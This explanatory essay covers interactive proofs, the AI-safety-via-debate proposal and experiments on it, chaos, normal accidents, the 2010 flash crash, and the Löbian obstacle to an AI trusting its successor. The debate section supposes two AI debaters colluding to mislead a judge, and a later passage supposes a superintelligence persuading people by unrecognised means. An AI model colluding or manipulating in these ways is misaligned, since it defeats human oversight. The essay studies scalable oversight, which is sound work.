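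Researchers also don't know how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. In October OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about logic puzzles, that would be much faster than experts had thought possible, though not fast enough to put the problem in P. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are checking it, including two of the people who first proposed the hypothesis it would refute.

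A certificate shows that a puzzle has a solution. No one knows how to give a short certificate for every puzzle that has no solution, so a checker who wants to be sure of a "no" may need another method.

### Asking the prover questions

In the 1980s computer scientists showed that a checker can learn much more by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose Ann can't tell red from green, and Ben says that her two balls, which look identical to her, are different colours. She shows him the balls, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin out of his sight to decide whether to swap them. She then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be almost certain that the colours are different, although she still can't see the difference.

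The *sum-check protocol*, from about 1990, does this for long calculations. A powerful *prover* claims to know the sum of a great many values, and a much weaker *verifier* checks the claim without adding them up. An example with only four values shows how it works. Let

f(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy*

and let *x* and *y* each be 0 or 1. The four values of f are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the prover claims that they add up to 4. Both sides do all their arithmetic modulo 101, as if on a clock with 101 hours.

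The prover adds the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 but leaves *x* as a variable. This gives *x* + 3*x*, so the first message is 4*x*. The verifier adds the values of 4*x* at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim. To test whether 4*x* is the right expression, the verifier then picks a random value of *x* from 0 to 100 as a challenge. If the challenge is *x* = 3, then 4*x* is 12.

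The prover now has to show that f(3, 0) + f(3, 1) is 12, and sends the second message, 3 + 6*y*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for *y* and gets 3 + 9 = 12, as required. The verifier then picks another random number, *y* = 5, for which the message gives 33. Finally, the verifier works out f(3, 5) directly from the formula and gets 3 + 2 × 3 × 5 = 33. This matches the message, so the verifier accepts the claim.

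Suppose the prover had falsely claimed a total of 5. The message 4*x* would fail immediately, so the prover would have to send another, such as 1 + 3*x*, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. The verifier accepts only straight lines here, and two different lines meet at most once. These two meet at *x* = 1. The random challenge therefore has at most 1 chance in 101 of picking a point where the false line gives the true value. At *x* = 3 the false line gives 10 instead of 12, so the prover must defend another false claim. The second challenge also has at most 1 chance in 101 of missing the error, so the chance that the verifier accepts a false total is at most 2 in 101, or about 2%.

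This works only if the prover can't predict the challenges. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 3 could claim a total of 5 and send 41 + 24*x*. The values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 41 + 65 = 106, which is 5 modulo 101, as claimed. At *x* = 3 the expression gives 113, which is 12 modulo 101, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the test.

The verifier could easily add up four values without the protocol. But 100 variables give about 10³⁰ values, and the protocol still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of f. If no variable is squared and the clock has 2⁶¹ − 1 hours instead of 101, the chance of error is about one in 23 quadrillion.

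People can also turn a logic puzzle into a formula that equals 1 for every solution and 0 for everything else, by writing "and" as multiplication and "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. The sum is then the number of solutions. If the clock has more hours than there could be solutions, a sum of 0 means that the puzzle has no solution, the kind of claim that lacked a short certificate.

Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to prove that *IP = PSPACE*. IP is the class of problems whose answers a prover can establish by answering questions from a verifier with limited time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about whether a player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A superintelligence could therefore convince us that one side has a winning strategy, even if we could never analyse the game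 and had no reason to trust the machine. Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, we would know who wins without having learned how to play.

### Questions without a formula

The sum-check protocol needs an exact formula. A false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a single random test will probably expose it. Arguments in words don't have this property. A thousand-sentence report on whether a dam is safe might contain only one false sentence, and checking ten sentences at random would miss it 99% of the time.

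Two features of the protocol may still be useful. The prover has to commit to an answer before knowing which part the verifier will examine, and each round replaces a large claim with a smaller one, until the verifier can check the last one alone. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method with both features for questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems give competing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person decides who wins. The opponent takes the place of the random challenge, because it is trying to win and so has a reason to look for even one false sentence in the other system's argument.

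Suppose an AI system gives a total for a million invoices. It must also state the total for each half of the pile, and its opponent chooses the half whose total it thinks is wrong. They divide that half in the same way and continue. After 20 rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge can read it. If the original total was right and the system answers honestly, every smaller total is right too, so the opponent can't win. If the original total was wrong, an opponent who knows the true figures can always choose a half whose stated total is wrong.

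Irving and colleagues showed that if both systems play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly decide any question in PSPACE. Real systems don't play perfectly, and an honest debater may detect that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step in a very large argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras address this problem by having one system divide a claim into parts and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the estimates. Nobody knows how many practical questions meet this condition.

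Experiments with debate have had mixed but fairly encouraging results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read, while two language models that had read them argued for different answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This setting suits debate well because the debaters could quote passages the judges had not seen.

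*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, used weaker language models as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But when they could see the same material as the debaters, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser.

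The two 2024 experiments used models much weaker than today's. Researchers can score the judges only on questions whose answers they already know, so they can't directly measure how well debate works on questions no human can answer.

Debate has other weaknesses. Judges may favour the more persuasive side, and two systems with similar training may make the same mistakes. In the example of the million invoices, the judge reads only one and has to assume that the opponent did its best to find an error. If both systems aim to get a wrong total accepted, they can lead the judge to a correct invoice.

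## Why do systems whose parts are understood still surprise their makers?

People can know every rule a system follows and still be unable to predict what it will do next. The output of a one-line formula can be impossible to forecast accurately, trading programs that each work as designed can crash a market together, and a chess program can play moves its programmers would never have found. These surprises have different causes, and in each case people can still understand the system in some ways.

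### A formula with one line

The *logistic map* turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into 4*x*(1 − *x*) and repeats this with each result. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.922 and 0.289. Starting from 0.201, it gives nearly the same numbers: 0.642, 0.919 and 0.298. But by the eighth step the first sequence has reached 0.40 and the second 0.13.

We can see why by writing *x* as sin²(*a*) for some angle *a*. Then 4*x*(1 − *x*) is 4 sin²(*a*) cos²(*a*), which equals sin²(2*a*), so each step doubles the angle. Any error in the angle doubles too, and the error in *x* doubles on average. Suppose we know the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁵, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Fifty doublings multiply the error by about 10¹⁵, so after about 50 steps the error is as large as the whole range of *x* and the forecast is worthless.

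Better measurements hardly help. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system can last:

T = (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε)

Here ε is the starting error, δ is the largest error we accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and *C* is a constant. For the logistic map, λ is the natural logarithm of 2. If we take *C* as 1 and accept errors of up to 0.1, a starting error of 10⁻¹⁵ allows about 46 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately would add only about ten steps.

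The difficulty is knowing the starting value precisely enough, not the amount of calculation. Each step doubles the angle, so sin²(2ⁿ*a*) gives the value after *n* steps directly. But to use this formula for the thousandth step, we would need to know the starting value to about 300 decimal places.

We do, however, know the long-run behaviour exactly. For almost every starting value (0.75, which never changes, is an exception), the share of steps on which *x* is below some number *b* approaches (2/π) arcsin √*b*. So *x* spends about 20.5% of its time below 0.1, the same above 0.9, and only 12.8% between 0.4 and 0.6. We can also prove that *x* always stays between 0 and 1. Chaos prevents us from predicting individual values far ahead, but we understand the mechanism completely and can prove some of its properties.

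Many physical systems are predictable as a whole even though their parts are not. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the air pressure stays steady.

Ganguly also argues that no reasoning system can work out how far ahead it can predict in every chaotic environment. The preprint only sketches a proof. The claim is about a single method for all environments, so it doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular one, as we just did for the logistic map.

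### Rules without a shortcut

Even if we know a computer program's exact input, there may be no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls this *computational irreducibility*. He studied it in *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

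Some rules have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. After 1,024 steps, its value depends on only two starting cells, the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. The same pattern holds for any other power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so we can find a cell's value after a million steps by looking at 128 starting cells.

Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 or if at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1, but not if both conditions are true. If the row starts with a single 1, that cell's later values look random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether they can be calculated faster than step by step.

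Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, point out that Wolfram's claim that most complicated automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on computer experiments. Mathematicians have proved a narrower result, that rule 110 can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. It follows that no algorithm can answer every question about rule 110's long-run behaviour, and no method can skip nearly all the work for every starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld count this as proof that rule 110 is irreducible. But particular rows can be easy to predict, such as a row where every cell starts at 0 and therefore stays at 0 forever.

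Salamon and colleagues connect Wolfram's idea with the work of Manuel Blum, a computer scientist who proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. According to his *speedup theorem*, for any computable amount of improvement we choose, there is a problem for which every program can be improved by that much. If we choose an exponential improvement, then whenever one program takes 2ᵗ steps on a large enough input, another takes at most *t*.

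These problems always have a quicker program, which looks like the opposite of irreducibility. But Blum later showed that no algorithm can find the faster program in every case, so we could know that a shortcut exists and have no general method for finding it. Salamon and colleagues offer as speculation that the fastest known way to predict some physical processes may always be to run them. Blum constructed his problems specially for the theorem, and nobody has shown that a brain or a trained network resembles one of them.

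Even when nobody can predict every detail, people may be able to predict coarser facts. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for these by grouping the cells of an automaton into blocks, giving each block a single value, and searching for a rule that the blocks follow. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that seem random. But when the two researchers grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1, the blocks followed rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1.

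This works because under rule 146, a row of three or more 1s can come only from a row of 1s two cells longer. Every long row of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. A row that starts with 3,000 cells will have 1,000 left after 1,000 steps, whatever the cells around it do.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules, though some of these were as complicated as the originals. They failed with rule 30 and don't know whether more computing power would have helped. For rule 110, they found that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row, which is predictable but trivial. An irreducible system can therefore have predictable features, but they may not be the ones people care about. For example, a proof that an AI system will never print a certain meaningless string of letters would not help a company find out whether the system will deceive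 customers.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Another instrument suggested there was too much water in the system, so they reduced the emergency cooling. Each of these faults is easy to understand, but the operators had to work out the combination while it was happening.

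Perrow identified two features that make such accidents likely. One is *complex interaction*, where parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, where one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a department can rearrange its classes if a lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both features. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of Perrow's book, describes a major accident in such a setting as almost inevitable. Perrow called these accidents normal because they result from how the system is built, not because they are common.

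Safety measures can make the problem worse if they add more interacting parts. Perrow also thought that complex interactions and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management, because people on the spot need the freedom to improvise when interactions are complex but need to follow fixed procedures immediately when coupling is tight.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the stock-market regulator, the SEC, and the futures regulator, the CFTC, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

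Prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, told the Senate that the company had set no minimum price and no minimum duration for the sale. A sale of the same size had once taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

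High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They don't usually hold many for long, so they soon began to sell. As the volume rose, the company's program sold faster. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell about 900 in the next. If computers pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it tries to sell 4,500, although nobody new wants to buy.

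Something like this happened at 2:45 p.m., when high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, among themselves and with others, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of that morning's level. Other traders were buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares to profit from the difference, so the fall spread to the stock market.

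At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, while the company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares had a second crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and the people in charge had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared that a catastrophe they hadn't heard about had caused the fall. With so few buyers left, some sell orders met *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that firms had placed only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Shares sold for a penny, or for $100,000. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*, reported that 326 securities fell by more than 60% and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

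Most of these programs did what their owners had built them to do. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the previous three days, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. This is consistent with the official account if the same behaviour was harmless in a calm market and harmful in one with few buyers. The company's sale was not enough to cause the crash by itself either. By 2:45 its program had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half the net sales by investors of its kind.

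The people who wrote these programs understood how their own programs worked, but not how the whole market did. Regulators worked out much of this within five months. Gensler said they had more than 14 million messages from that day to analyse for the main E-Mini contract alone. Their account was still incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on 6 May, by placing large orders he intended to cancel.

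*AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticizes regulators for often assuming that a single faulty part caused the trouble, and so requiring each firm to test its own algorithms. Such tests would probably have missed this crash. Some of the rules that followed in 2010 were better suited to the problem. Schapiro described a ban on stub quotes and new pauses in trading for any covered share whose price moves by 10% in five minutes. A pause loosens the coupling, so it can help even if nobody knows what will start the next crash.

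The damage was also limited. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* points out that markets had recovered from every flash crash within minutes, and considers the 2008 financial crisis much more worrying. This is reassuring about stock exchanges, which can cancel trades, but not about systems whose failures can't be reversed, such as a nuclear plant that releases radiation.

### Organisations that rarely fail

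Other researchers reply to Perrow that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents, usually citing air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *It's time to step it up* lists some of the reasons: people's skills and responsibilities overlap, staff have time to share information and to train, and the organisation makes room for different points of view. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds learning from near misses and using simulations to imagine failures. A crew doesn't have to predict every combination of faults if somebody is likely to notice one early and knows how to respond.

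Both theories are hard to test. Perrow doesn't say when an accident has to happen, so forty safe years at one plant wouldn't refute him. His critics often choose organisations to study because of their good records, which may partly be luck. If a hundred organisations each had a 2% chance of a serious accident every year, about 55 would get through thirty years without one.

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, and he found so many near misses that he sided mostly with Perrow. *High reliability organizations* leaves open whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality". The practices probably reduce accidents, even if they can't eliminate them. But carrier crews learn from repeating the same operations thousands of times, and people who deploy a new kind of machine don't have that experience.

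### Predicting a better player

A system can surprise its makers by being more skilled than they are, even if it has no chaos and no unplanned interactions. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge noticed this problem when he tried to write about characters more intelligent than himself. Deep Blue's engineers faced it too, because they would have had to play as well as their machine to predict its every move. Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes this unpredictability from randomness. A random player's moves are also unpredictable, but we expect that player to lose. As a player improves, we become more confident that they will win, even though their moves become harder to predict.

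Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the machine. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

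The proof refutes anyone who claims to foresee every decision unaided, but it doesn't show that each decision is unpredictable. If we have two noughts in a line at noughts and crosses and the third square is empty, a superintelligence that wants to avoid losing, and can't win at once, will block it. A beginner might miss the threat, so here greater skill makes the move easier to predict. Yampolskiy's suggestion that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence is therefore wrong for simple situations.

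A person with tools can also predict a machine that is cleverer than they are. If a chess program never chooses at random, even a weak player can learn its move in advance by running an exact copy on the same position. This kind of prediction requires running a copy of the system, but it may be all that a safety inspector needs.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance, and he quotes several writers who think we could know quite a lot about a superintelligence. Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule things out. Arbital gives the example of chemistry, which we know well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. It expresses much less confidence about human psychology, where people keep discovering new ways to influence one another. A clever enough agent might persuade us by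 a method we wouldn't recognise even if we saw it beforehand. The Spectre attack showed that people can be wrong about how completely they understand even a machine they built.

An unpredictable system can still be safe. Passengers don't know where a lift will go next, but engineers can prove that its controller never moves it with the doors open. So Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible doesn't follow from unpredictability.

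His better argument is that knowing the goal isn't enough, because most ways of reaching it have harmful side effects. When a friend drives someone to the airport, the passenger also expects the friend not to run anyone over, and that expectation depends on what else the friend cares about. For an AI system, we would need to know what it will avoid as well as what it is trying to achieve.

### Trusting a successor

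The same problem arises when one machine designs another. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's conclusion that an agent must be able to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. People do this when they approve a lift controller without a list of its future journeys, relying instead on a rule that the controller always follows.

Suppose machine A runs a chemical plant and is due to hand control to a more capable machine, B. A designs B to act only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. A can't predict what B will do, but it can reason that B will have proved in T that any action it takes is safe, and therefore that the action will be safe.

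The last step assumes that whatever T proves about safety is true. If A also reasons in T, A generally can't justify this assumption. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no such system can prove its own consistency.

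Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. This is equivalent to saying that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so T can prove P.

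So A can't approve B's proofs in advance unless A can already prove that each of B's actions is safe, which would require foreseeing them. If T included the assumption for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

One workaround is to give A a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. A can then approve B, which uses only T. But B can approve only a successor with a still weaker system. If A starts with ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, and each generation gives one up, none are left after ten generations. Each successor can therefore prove less than the one before, although people usually expect successors to become more capable.

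Another way is to check each proof when it appears. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent A from confirming every step of a particular proof in T and accepting the conclusion. A small, fixed proof checker could also check the proofs and block any action whose proof fails. The checker would have to stay in place however much B rewrote the rest of itself, and B could use only axioms that the checker accepts.

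That restriction may matter if B reasons in a stronger system. For example, if the safety of an action depended on Goodstein's theorem, a checker that accepted only the standard axioms of arithmetic would reject B's correct proof from set theory. Somebody would have to decide whether to accept more axioms, and checking proofs couldn't settle that question.

Mathematicians have faced the same decision. If the axioms of set theory are consistent, mathematicians can't prove it from those axioms alone. They trust the axioms because they seem reasonable and a century of use has produced no known contradiction. A designer could trust a successor's axioms for similar reasons, though these fall short of a proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that learns to treat its own later estimates as reliable. It avoids some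 of the difficulty by giving up certainty, but it is far too slow to use.

The Löbian obstacle applies to a successor that acts only on proofs. An ordinary trained network doesn't work this way, so its designers need other grounds for trusting it long before Löb's theorem becomes their main problem.
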